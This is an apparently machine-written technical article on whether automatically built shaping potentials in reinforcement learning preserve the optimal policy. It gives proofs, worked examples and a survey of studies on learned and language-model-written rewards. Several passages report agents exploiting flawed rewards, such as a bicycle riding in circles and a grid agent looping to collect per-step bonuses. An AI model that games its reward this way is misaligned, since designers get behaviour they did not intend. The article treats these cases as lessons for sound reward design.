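# Do automatically constructed shaping potentials preserve the optimal policy?

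## The policy invariance guarantee and its conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward shaping gives the agent extra reward during training so that it learns faster, but the extra reward can also change the behaviour it learns. A theorem from 1999 shows that the best behaviour stays the same if the designer assigns each state of the task a number, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at every step. Designers used to write potentials by hand. Software now often builds them from demonstrations, learned models or language models, and the theorem applies only if the construction meets its conditions.

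### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward R(s,a,s') for each such step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent tries to make its discounted return large:

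r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

The Q-value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The value V(s) is the largest Q-value in s. An optimal policy always takes an action with the largest Q-value, so a change to the rewards that preserves the ranking of actions in every state also preserves the optimal policies.

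Many tasks have sparse rewards, which arrive rarely and usually late. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot arm that registers success only after reaching for, grasping and placing an object. An agent that starts by moving at random may never complete that sequence, which leaves it with nothing to learn from. Animal trainers face the same problem and reward intermediate steps. In an example from Parr's *Shaping* (2024), a trainer teaches a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. The shaping reward F similarly rewards a program for intermediate steps. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it on R alone.

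### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known failure of shaping comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, who wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they paid the agent for driving towards the goal and charged it nothing for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In the passage that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes, they add that "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". On part of each circle the bicycle heads towards the goal and earns reward, and the rest of the circle is free. (The story has drifted in retelling. *ELLA* (2021), a paper on shaping with learned language abstractions, has the agent circling the goal, and Parr's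 version blames a reward for balancing.)

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal makes a step forward worth +2, while a step back is still worth −1, so a step forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than it could on any trip to the goal.

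To fix this, the shaping reward must subtract as much for a step back as it adds for a step forward. Suppose the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the shaping reward is the change in potential. The step back then gives a total reward of −4, and the round trip gives −2, the same as without shaping.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and pay the shaping reward in the difference form:

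F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

If the shaping reward has the difference form, every policy that is optimal with shaping is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This property is called policy invariance. The theorem also has a converse: without further assumptions about the task, a shaping reward that lacks the difference form may produce suboptimal policies. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policies. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace a result similar to the theorem's forward direction back to Porteus in 1975.

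The quickest way to see why the forward direction holds is to add up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and discount each one as the agent would:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) when the agent arrives in s₁. The second subtracts γΦ(s₁) when the agent leaves. The same happens at s₂, s₃ and every later state. This cancellation is telescoping, and after n steps only the two ends survive:

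γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence −Φ(s₀), because s₀ comes before its first action. In a task that never ends, the remainder, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to every policy's return, so it does not change which policy is best.

A second proof, which Klassen sets out, works state by state. It starts from the Bellman equation, by which a Q-value equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

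Q(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γ max Q(s',a') ]

E stands for the average over possible next states s', and the maximum runs over the next actions a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s') inside the average and take it away again. Since Φ(s') is the same number for every a', the part taken away can move inside the maximum:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s',a') − Φ(s')) ]

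The two terms after R are the shaping reward F. Write Q'(s,a) for Q(s,a) − Φ(s), and the line becomes

Q'(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + F + γ max Q'(s',a') ]

which is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards that equation has only one solution, so the Q-values of the shaped task are

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the Q-value of every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions does not change. The identity also holds for the Q-values of any fixed policy, not only the optimal one. The gap between a given policy and the best one is therefore the same with or without shaping, and a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is nearly optimal in the original. This matters because training seldom reaches the exact optimum.

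### A small example, and a correction about loops

A task with four states is enough to check all this by hand. From A, the agent can finish, which ends the episode in G with a reward of 1; quit, which ends the episode in X with a reward of 0; or move to B with a reward of 0. The only move from B is back to A, also with a reward of 0. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(B) = 0.5, and Φ = 0 in the other three states.

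Without shaping, finishing has a Q-value of 1 and quitting has a Q-value of 0. Stepping to B first delays the finish by two steps, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With shaping, the step from A to B earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The step back earns −0.5, which is discounted to −0.45 because it comes one step later. These shaping rewards sum to 0, so visiting B once and then finishing is still worth 0.81, and finishing immediately is still best.

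With discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop do not generally add up to zero, although people often explain the theorem as if they did. Parr offers zero-sum loops as the intuition for the undiscounted case, γ = 1. If the agent starts the same loop from B, it earns −0.5 on the way to A and 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 on the way back, a loss of 0.095. In general, a loop of n steps that begins and ends in s earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero only if γ is 1 or Φ(s) is 0. With discounting, the total is positive if Φ(s) is negative, and negative potentials are common because "minus the distance to the goal" is a natural choice.

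Later shaping rewards cancel whatever the agent gains from a loop. Suppose again that Φ(B) = 0.5, and that two agents start in B. One goes to A and finishes, and its shaping rewards total −0.5. The other goes round the loop once before finishing. Its shaping rewards are −0.5, +0.405 and −0.405, which also total −0.5. The agents differ only in task return, the discounted sum of the original rewards, which is 0.9 for the direct route and about 0.73 for the detour. Bahrpeyma points out that telescoping guarantees that no policy can raise its shaped return by looping, which is a weaker claim than that a loop's shaping rewards sum to zero.

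### What the converse leaves open

The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state the converse more fully. If F does not have the difference form, then there exist transition probabilities and a task reward for which no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it. That environment need not be the one at hand, so in a fixed environment, shaping rewards without the difference form may also be harmless.

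In the four-state task, a bonus that does not come from a potential may or may not change the optimal policy. Suppose a flat bonus of 0.1 for each arrival in B replaces the potential, with no penalty for leaving. No potential that is 0 at G and X produces these rewards. A shaping reward of 0 for finishing forces Φ(A) to be 0, and a shaping reward of 0 for the step from B to A then forces Φ(B) to be 0, so the step from A to B would earn no bonus. The guarantee therefore no longer applies, but the optimal policy is unchanged, because looping forever earns only 0.1 + 0.081 + …, or about 0.53, while finishing earns 1. If the reward for finishing were 0.5, the same bonus would make endless looping the best policy.

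A method can also guarantee invariance in another way. *ELLA* gives the agent a bonus for completing a low-level task relevant to its instruction, at most once per low-level instruction per episode. It subtracts these bonuses at the last step of a successful episode, so that success brings the same return as it would without them. The method aims to preserve the optimal policy in states from which the agent can still solve the task. When a construction breaks the difference form, therefore, one must examine the particular task or find a separate proof to tell whether the optimal policy has changed.

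### Automatic construction and the conditions to test

The forward theorem asks nothing about the quality of Φ. A terrible potential can slow learning down and waste exploration, but the optimal policy stays put. A good one helps a great deal, and the ideal is the value function V itself. In the four-state task V(A) is 1 and V(B) is 0.9. With those numbers as potentials, and 0 at G and X, the immediate shaped reward in A is 0 for finishing, −0.19 for stepping to B and −1 for quitting. The agent can read off the right action without looking ahead at all. (For simple learners that keep a table of Q-values, shaping amounts to starting the table at Φ.)

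Designers don't know V in advance, so they approximate it. For a grid world in which moves succeed with probability 0.8 and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues used Φ = −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal. Few tasks allow such a simple formula, but the theorem holds for any Φ, so designers can let an algorithm construct one.

"Automatically constructed" here covers every potential whose values come from data, a learned model or an algorithm rather than from a designer's own estimate for each state. Bahrpeyma's review includes potentials and related signals derived from the agent's own value estimates, demonstrations, predictive models of the environment, language models that write reward code, and vision-language models, which process images and text and can update a potential from preferences between trajectories. Some potentials are constructed without learning. *RECREG*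 (2026), a method for keeping an agent within safety rules while it trains, represents the rule as an automaton, a machine whose state tracks progress through the rule, and bases the potential on shortest-path lengths in the automaton. In one of its grid-world tests, the learner with this shaping settled on a suboptimal policy. This result alone does not show that the potential changed the optimal policy, because the theorem guarantees only that the same policies remain optimal, not that a learner will reach one of them.

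Whatever the source, invariance is guaranteed as long as the agent's choices cannot change the remainder. The proofs above rely on five conditions to ensure this, and automatic construction can violate each of them.

- The agent receives the difference γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and not the score Φ(s') alone, and γ is the agent's own discount factor. Parr notes that practitioners sometimes skip the discount. In the four-state task each lap from A to B and back would then leave a profit of 0.05.
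- The terminal potential, that of a state in which an episode ends, is fixed beforehand, normally at zero. An episode that stops after n steps leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) standing, and the agent may have a say in both where and when it stops.
- The potential does not depend on the action. The proof subtracts one number from all the actions in a state, and a number that varies between actions can reorder them.
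- The potential depends on history only if the training process tracks that history consistently, as part of the state. Ng and colleagues did so in a grid world where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order: they enlarged the state to record which flags it already had.
- A state has the same potential when the agent arrives as when it next departs. This does not rule out a dynamic potential, one that changes while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that invariance survives if each step uses the potential current at departure for s and the one current at arrival for s'. If an update changes the potential of s' between the agent's arrival there and its departure, the two terms no longer cancel.

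## Learned scores paid as bonuses instead of differences

Most learned models of progress score one state at a time. The difference form needs two scores, one for the state reached and one for the state left. The most common fault in automatic shaping is to leave out the second, so the training code adds the score of the state reached to the task reward without subtracting the score of the state left. Reward code written by language models has the same fault when it rewards each step forward without penalizing steps back. Even if the scores are excellent, the bonuses do not telescope, so the theorem does not apply.

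### Four faulty rewards in the four-state task

This example reuses the four-state task, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0.5 in B and 0 elsewhere. The table compares the difference form with four similar rewards. Finishing at once is worth 1 in every row.

| Shaping reward | A to B | B to A | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference form, γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Raw score, Φ(s') | 0.5 | 0 | 2.63 |
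| Difference form with negative values clipped to zero | 0.45 | 0 | 2.37 |
| Undiscounted difference, Φ(s') − Φ(s) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.26 |
| Difference form, weighted 1 in A and 0.5 in B | 0.45 | −0.25 | 1.18 |

With the raw score, the agent earns 0.5 each time it arrives in B, which it can do every second step. Looping forever is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + …, or 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63. Even visiting B once and then finishing is better than finishing directly, since it earns 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. Endless looping beats finishing whenever Φ(B) exceeds 0.19. With γ = 0.99, the threshold drops to about 0.02 because later laps count for almost as much as the first.

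The effect of a raw score paid as a bonus also depends on where the score's zero lies. Suppose every score is −0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the goal is three steps away. The agent loses 0.5 on each of the first two steps and then collects 1, for a discounted total of −0.5 − 0.45 + 0.81 = −0.14. Quitting at once earns 0, so the agent quits. Many learned scores have no natural zero. Models that learn from comparisons ("this image is closer to the goal than that one") usually compute the probability of a preference from the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score fits the data equally well. If the scores are paid as bonuses, the extra 10 per step would outweigh the task reward in any environment where the agent can prolong the episode. In the difference form, with the terminal potential held at zero, the same change does not affect the optimal policies.

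Designers who want to reward progress without punishing exploration may clip negative differences to 0. The −0.5 for leaving B then becomes 0, and looping gives a discounted return of 0.45/0.19 = 2.37, the same flaw as in the bicycle's reward. To limit the size of the signal, a designer can instead clip the score before taking the difference, since a clipped score is still a potential.

The undiscounted difference is easier to miss, because it looks right. It equals the correct shaping reward plus a leftover:

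Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s')

With the undiscounted difference, each arrival in a promising state adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ to the reward. In the four-state task this makes looping forever worth 0.26, which is not enough to change the best policy. The best policy does change when the agent can stay in a state whose potential exceeds the reward for finishing. For example, suppose a state beside a goal worth 1 has a potential of 2, and the agent can either finish or stay there. With the discounted difference, staying gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 per step, or −2 in total, and finishing gives 1 − 2 = −1. Finishing is ahead by 1, as it is without shaping. With the undiscounted difference, staying forever gives 0 and finishing gives −1, so the agent stays.

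Using the agent's own discount factor in the shaping reward fixes this. Moving γ closer to 1 does not, because the leftover reward per step shrinks but the rewards still add up to (1 − γ)Φ/(1 − γ) = Φ over an endless wait.

Weighting a valid shaping reward can do similar damage if the weight varies by state. A constant weight β is harmless, because β[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] is the difference form for the potential βΦ. But suppose a network learns a weight w(s) for each state, for example to reduce shaping where it seems unhelpful. Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020 to learn how far an agent should use a given shaping reward. With state-dependent weights, arriving in s' adds γw(s)Φ(s'), and leaving it one step later subtracts γw(s')Φ(s'). These terms cancel only if the two weights are equal or the potential is zero. In the four-state task, with a weight of 1 in A, any weight below about 0.58 in B makes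 endless looping better than finishing. Moving the weight inside the potential fixes this by using γw(s')Φ(s') − w(s)Φ(s), which telescopes for any fixed w.

### The same kind of score as a bonus and as a potential

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) compares using a learned score as a bonus and as a difference on simulated robots. Its method, VLM-PBRS, shows a vision-language model two images of the robot and a short description of the goal, and asks which image better achieves the goal. A second network learns from these answers to score images. The agent receives the scores as differences, scaled to stay below the reward for success, and the program recomputes stored rewards whenever the scores change.

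Müller and Kudenko compare their method with RL-VLM-F (2024), which learns scores from the same kind of answers but gives the agent the score itself as reward, rather than the difference between scores. RL-VLM-F was designed for tasks with no other reward, a use Bahrpeyma calls reward replacement, where there is no task return to preserve. Müller and Kudenko added its score to the task reward, which makes it a bonus of the kind in the table's second row.

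They tested both methods in Meta-World, where a robot arm manipulates an object on a table, and in Franka Kitchen, where the scene contains many other objects. The task reward was 1 for every step with the target object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. They trained each method five times per task and measured task return, which is lower for agents that succeed slowly or fail to stay at the goal.

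VLM-PBRS improved on the task reward alone in every task, though only slightly in two. The bonus did about as well as VLM-PBRS for opening a window and opening a microwave, but led to worse policies for pressing a button, turning a stove knob and flipping a light switch.

Müller and Kudenko also checked the vision-language models' answers against the true positions of the objects, using 10,000 ordered pairs of images per task. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% for opening a drawer to 75.3% for the microwave, where always choosing the same side would score 49.5%. In Meta-World the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. The bonus was not reliably better on tasks with more accurate labels. It did badly on the stove knob, where accuracy was 70.2%, and well on the window, where it was 54.7%. The test images came from expert runs, so the labels may have been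 more or less accurate on the clumsy behaviour of early training.

On the drawer and door tasks, where the VLM's answers were no better than chance, VLM-PBRS still did slightly better than training without shaping. Müller and Kudenko contrast this with the bonus, which can do worse than no shaping.

The bonus clearly failed, but the reason is less clear. Müller and Kudenko blame wrong labels for creating wrong incentives. But their episodes had a fixed length of 500 or 280 steps, so the agent could not gain by delaying the end. Their published settings also list a sigmoid output for the scoring networks, which keeps scores between 0 and 1. If the bonus stays in that range, an agent staying at the goal earns at least 1 per step, and an agent staying anywhere else earns at most 1. The bonus would then change the optimal policy only if the network scored the goal far below other states. Even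 if the optimal policy had not changed, an agent that settled for a steady bonus and never found the goal would produce equally bad learning curves. The experiment supports using the difference form in practice, but it does not show how often the bonus changed the optimal policy.

Müller and Kudenko also tested the effect of label errors on the door-opening task. They replaced the vision-language model with a labeller that knew the true answer and gave the wrong one at a chosen rate, and they ran each setting 20 times. When more than half the labels were wrong, the agents tended to start out slower than agents without shaping. Yet even with every label wrong, they learned the task and ended up ahead of the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading potential may still have made exploration more efficient. They did not run a matching test with an all-wrong bonus, so the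 results don't show how much label error a bonus could tolerate.

### Reward code from language models

A language model can also write the reward function itself instead of producing scores. Two systems from 2024 established this approach. Text2Reward turns a task description and a compact summary of the environment into code that gives a reward at nearly every step. Eureka has GPT-4 write reward functions, trains agents on hundreds of candidates in parallel simulations, and improves the functions through evolutionary search. This search selects rewards that work in testing and does not require the code to have the difference form.

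In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how code of this kind fails. They acknowledge that their generated rewards "carry no policy-invariance guarantee" because the rewards omit the discount correction and may include penalties for standing still. They add that a one-time milestone bonus avoids endless accumulation but can still change which route an agent prefers.

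Their main tests used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with goals, doors, keys and hazards. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a Python reward function from a short description, and an agent trained on it for 3,000 episodes. They repeated this with ten random seeds, using a new reward function each time. The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes for four of the nine grid worlds. For the "revised" column, the language model could rewrite the reward function up to three times after short trial runs.

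| Task | No shaping | First attempt | Revised | Hand-written bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (fetch a key, open a door, reach the goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor (find a key among rooms off a corridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap (cross lava through a gap) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find the goal across four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

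The DoorKey average combines runs that nearly always succeeded with runs that nearly always failed. To find out why they differed, Wang and colleagues tested each of five reward functions with the same five training seeds. They attribute 96% of the variation in success to the choice of reward function, with an uncertainty interval from 66% to 100%.

One of the failed functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting this reward and succeeded about 5% of the time. The same sum as in the four-state task explains why. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 at every step approaches a total of 0.02/0.01 = 2 in a long episode, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. Turns earned nothing, which lowers the total somewhat but still leaves it well above the goal reward.

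Wang and colleagues call this pattern reward flooding. The other common failure was a simpler coding mistake about the environment, such as assigning the wrong meaning to an action number. Success rates alone cannot explain the low scores on LavaGap and FourRooms. An agent can fall short of the unshaped baseline because its reward favours the wrong policy or because 3,000 episodes were too few to learn the right one.

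Their remedy was to warn the language model if the average shaped reward exceeded 0.5 while the success rate stayed below 20%. The warning caught flooding but also raised false alarms. In a small rerun with three seeds, removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. On simulated running tasks, which have no success signal, the warning fired every time and led the language model to remove useful parts of the reward.

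The failure rates also come from a small model with a sparse prompt. When Wang and colleagues added a full description of the programming interface and a list of known mistakes to the prompt, Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% on DoorKey-8×8 and 84.2% on KeyCorridor on the first attempt. Better prompts and models produce better bonuses, but they are still bonuses rather than differences, so each one needs testing in the task where it will be used.

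### What progress reward models pay

Some newer methods use a model to estimate the fraction of the task completed and build the reward from changes in that estimate. Readers have to check the formula to know whether a method uses the difference form, because the name "progress reward" only suggests it.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the difference form in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*. GPT-4o breaks a robot task into subtasks and writes a function Φ that measures progress through them. The agent receives γΦ(s') − Φ(s) plus the task reward, a bonus for success. As a control, they gave the agent the progress value directly as a reward. Success in Meta-World then rose at first and later fell, while the reward per episode kept rising. This would be expected if the agents learned to collect progress rewards instead of completing the task.

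The same work shows how easily the discount factor in the shaping reward can differ from the one used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained SAC with γ = 0.99 and PPO with γ = 0.8, and their formula takes γ from the task definition. Hard-coding 0.99 in the reward function would have given the PPO agent an extra 0.19Φ each time it entered a state. *Length Value Model* (2026), a paper on predicting how much text a language model has left to write, states that invariance requires the same discount factor for the return and the shaping reward, and a potential that stays fixed during training.

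*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also rewards the agent with the correct discounted difference, with a terminal potential of zero. Progress models often learn from successful demonstrations, using elapsed time as the measure of progress, so their scores may keep rising even when a robot drops the cup it was carrying. To improve the score, Nie and colleagues added examples of stalls, losses and recoveries from real robot runs. Across 40 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 18 percentage points higher than with the task reward alone.

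One of their controls shows why a constant weight affects learning even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. A model trained further on only the comparisons between better and worse moments ordered those moments more reliably than the other models did. But its scores varied by an average of just 0.002 within a run, so at the fixed weight of 1 it gave the agent almost no guidance.

Some methods for language-model agents deliberately depart from the difference form. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) uses the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s), which needs no discount correction because γ = 1. It departs from the theorem only at the end of failed attempts, where it keeps the potential as partial credit.

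*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses two discount factors. A pretrained model scores an agent's progress through a sequence of milestones, and this score, Φ, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. The shaping reward uses γ = 0.99, but the returns the agent learns from are discounted at 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. The potential terms therefore don't fully cancel, and each arrival at a state adds a bonus of (0.99 − 0.9405)Φ, or about 0.05Φ. Zhao and colleagues derive these leftover terms, say they want them, and state that the result is not the policy-invariant construction.

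The leftover terms favour early progress. Zhao and colleagues compare two three-step runs that end at a potential of 1, one reaching it on the first step and the other on the last. In an undiscounted version of their formula, the early run's total is higher by 1 − 0.95², or about 0.1. An agent could therefore prefer a route that makes quick progress over one that succeeds slightly more often.

The hovering problem is milder here than in the worked example. An agent that waits forever in a state of potential Φ collects leftover reward worth (0.0495/0.0595)Φ, or about 0.83Φ. Since Φ never exceeds 1 and success earns a reward of 1, waiting cannot be worth more than a success one step away.

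Zhao and colleagues used the method to train three small language models on text-based household tasks and science experiments. Success rates were 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher than with GRPO, a standard method that compares several attempts at a task, in this case only by their final outcome. The team did not test the invariant version, in which equal discount factors make the leftovers vanish. The gain could come entirely from step-by-step feedback, which that version would also provide.

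### When a bonus is good enough

Practitioners can fairly reply that dense rewards without the difference form often work. For example, hand-written bonuses raised the success rate on DoorKey-8×8 from 2.3% to 100%. Preserving the optimal policy doesn't help if the agent never finds it in training, so a slightly suboptimal policy that opens the door may be more useful.

If the discounted bonuses over an episode always total between 0 and M, a policy that is optimal with the bonuses can fall short of the best task return by at most M. If it fell short by more, even the full M in bonuses could not make up the difference, and the policy with the best task return would score higher overall. A one-time bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key can therefore lower task return by at most 0.2. For a score of up to 1 added at every step with γ = 0.99, M is 100, which is too loose a bound to be useful for a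 task with a return of 1. Adding a learned score at every step therefore needs much stronger evidence than giving a small bonus once, which is a reasonable risk.

Testing can supply some of that evidence if the designer has a measure of success that does not depend on the bonus. Wang and colleagues had the language model write three reward functions, tested each briefly, and trained fully on the best. This reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 58.3% for a single attempt. This selection makes sense when simulation takes little compute and the agent will work in the test environment. It offers weaker protection on a physical robot, where trials are harder to run, or when the only measure of success is the score that the agent is learning to maximise.

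A bonus also suits an extra term that is meant to change behaviour, such as a penalty for using energy. Such a term belongs in the task reward, and the designer should judge the agent on the sum. If the extra term is only a guess about how promising a state is, there is much less reason to add it directly, because the difference form uses the same score and needs only one subtraction. Expert knowledge does not remove the risk either. On Meta-World's button-pressing task, VLM-PBRS reached the optimal policy sooner than the benchmark's dense reward, which people designed using exact object positions, even though only 59.4% of the VLM-PBRS labels were correct.

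## Potentials that are not zero where an episode ends

A shaping reward can have the difference form at every step and still change the optimal policy if the task has an ending. The sum of shaping rewards telescopes because each state's potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. The agent never leaves the last state of an episode, so that state's potential stays in the total. Learned potentials have this fault by default because the model also assigns a potential to the last state.

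### What the last state leaves behind

Telescoping cancels every potential except the first and the last, so in an episode of n steps

shaped return = task return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula to explain how shaping goes wrong in tasks that end. The agent's choices determine the final state and the number of steps to reach it, so the remainder γⁿΦ(sₙ) can favour one policy over another. Setting the terminal potential to zero removes this remainder.

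In the four-state task, with γ = 0.9 and Φ(A) = 0, suppose a learned model gives X a potential of 2 and G a potential of 0.5. With shaping, quitting earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and finishing earns 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, so the agent quits. A nonzero terminal potential has the same effect as adding γΦ(sₙ) to the reward for that ending. Quitting is therefore optimal under the shaped rewards but not under the original ones, where it earns 0 and finishing earns 1.

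The counterexample in Grześ has the same structure. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to an ending with reward 0 and potential 1000, and another leads to an ending with reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The worse ending therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, as practically every discount factor in use does.

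In conference slides, Grześ points out that two earlier rules for endings don't solve the problem. Ng and colleagues required a shaping reward of zero for actions taken in a goal state, which doesn't limit the potential the agent collects on entering that state. Grześ's own 2010 thesis set the shaping reward to zero for the step into the goal, but this only moves the remainder back one step, to γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁). Suppose one route passes through a state with potential 2 and ends with a reward of 0, while another passes through a state with potential 0 and ends with a reward of 1. If the code skips shaping on the last step, the agent earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on the first route and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on the second.

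With a terminal potential of zero, the shaping reward for the last step is −Φ(sₙ₋₁), so an agent that has reached a potential of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.9 when it succeeds. This penalty cancels the shaping reward the agent received as its potential rose, though it can look like a bug in a training log. Code that suppresses it removes the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

Giving every ending the same nonzero potential C is safe only if γ = 1 and every episode is sure to end. Grześ shows that every policy then collects exactly C, so the potential does no harm. With discounting, the remainder is γⁿC, which depends on the step n at which the episode ends. If G and X both have a potential of −2 in the four-state task, finishing earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, while moving between A and B forever earns 0, so the agent never finishes.

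The fault also affects tasks with several agents. Grześ describes a two-agent game with final rewards of 10, 9 and −10. No pair of strategies leading to −10 is stable, because one agent can do better by switching strategies. A large enough potential on the −10 ending makes that outcome stable.

### Why learned potentials break the condition

A learned potential maps an observation to a number, and nothing in the usual training methods pushes that number to zero for an image of a finished task. Bahrpeyma therefore says that designers must impose the terminal condition explicitly. A model that measures progress well will give its highest score to success.

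A high potential at the goal is often harmless. If Φ(G) = 1 and Φ(X) = 0, finishing in the four-state task earns 1.9 instead of 1, but it was already the best choice. The increase can change the optimal policy when a higher chance of success comes with a penalty. Suppose that, without discounting, a careful robot succeeds 80% of the time, while a rough one always succeeds but does damage that incurs a penalty of 0.3. With success worth 1, the careful policy earns 0.8 and the rough one 0.7. If the terminal potential raises the value of success to 2, the careful policy earns 1.6 and the rough one 1.7, so the rough policy becomes the better of the two.

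High scores for failed attempts are more dangerous. A model trained only on successful demonstrations may give a high score to a cup lying beside the shelf, because the task looks almost finished. If dropping the cup ends the episode, the robot keeps that score as a reward for dropping it.

The repair is one line of code that replaces Φ(s') with zero whenever the step ends the episode. The zero applies to a state only when the episode ends there. As Grześ notes, the same state can keep its ordinary potential in another episode that passes through it.

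### Adding a constant to the potential

The terminal condition also determines the effect of adding a constant to all the scores. Models that learn from comparisons do not determine this constant, and designers sometimes choose one deliberately. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) adds a constant to every potential except the terminal ones, to match the shaping rewards to the learner's initial value estimates.

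Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the shaping reward by γc − c for an ordinary step and by −c for a step that ends the episode. Take c = 5 in the four-state task, with the original Φ(B) = 0.5. The immediate reward falls from 1 to −4 for finishing, from 0 to −5 for quitting, and from 0.45 to −0.05 for the step from A to B. A learner whose estimates all start at zero will at first avoid both endings. With c = −5, the immediate reward is 6 for finishing and 5 for quitting, so the learner may settle for a while on whichever ending it finds first.

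The optimum does not move in either case. With c = 5, the full returns from A are −4 for finishing, −5 for quitting and −5 for looping forever, each exactly 5 lower than without the constant. Müller and Kudenko warn about the effect during training, when a large shift can attract exploration to any ending or repel it from all of them, including the goal. (How such shifts affect learning speed is a separate matter.)

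Adding the constant to the terminal potentials as well can change the optimum. The remainder then includes 5γⁿ, which is larger the sooner the episode ends. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 on the first step or 1.5 on the third. Without shaping, the later reward is better, since 0.81 × 1.5 is about 1.22. With 5 added to every state's potential, ending on the first step gains 4.5 and ending on the third gains about 3.65. The totals, before subtracting the same starting potential from both, are 5.5 and 4.86, so the agent takes the smaller reward. The same problem occurs when a designer adds a constant to every reward in a task that ends. Müller and Kudenko point out that this amounts to shaping with a constant potential that isn't zero at the end.

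### Real endings and time limits

Many training episodes stop only because time runs out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning tasks, separates termination, when the agent reaches a final state, from truncation, when a time limit stops an episode that could have continued. The future is worth 0 after termination, but after truncation the learner should use its own estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards it did not see, which is called bootstrapping. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this treatment as standard for learners that reuse stored experience.

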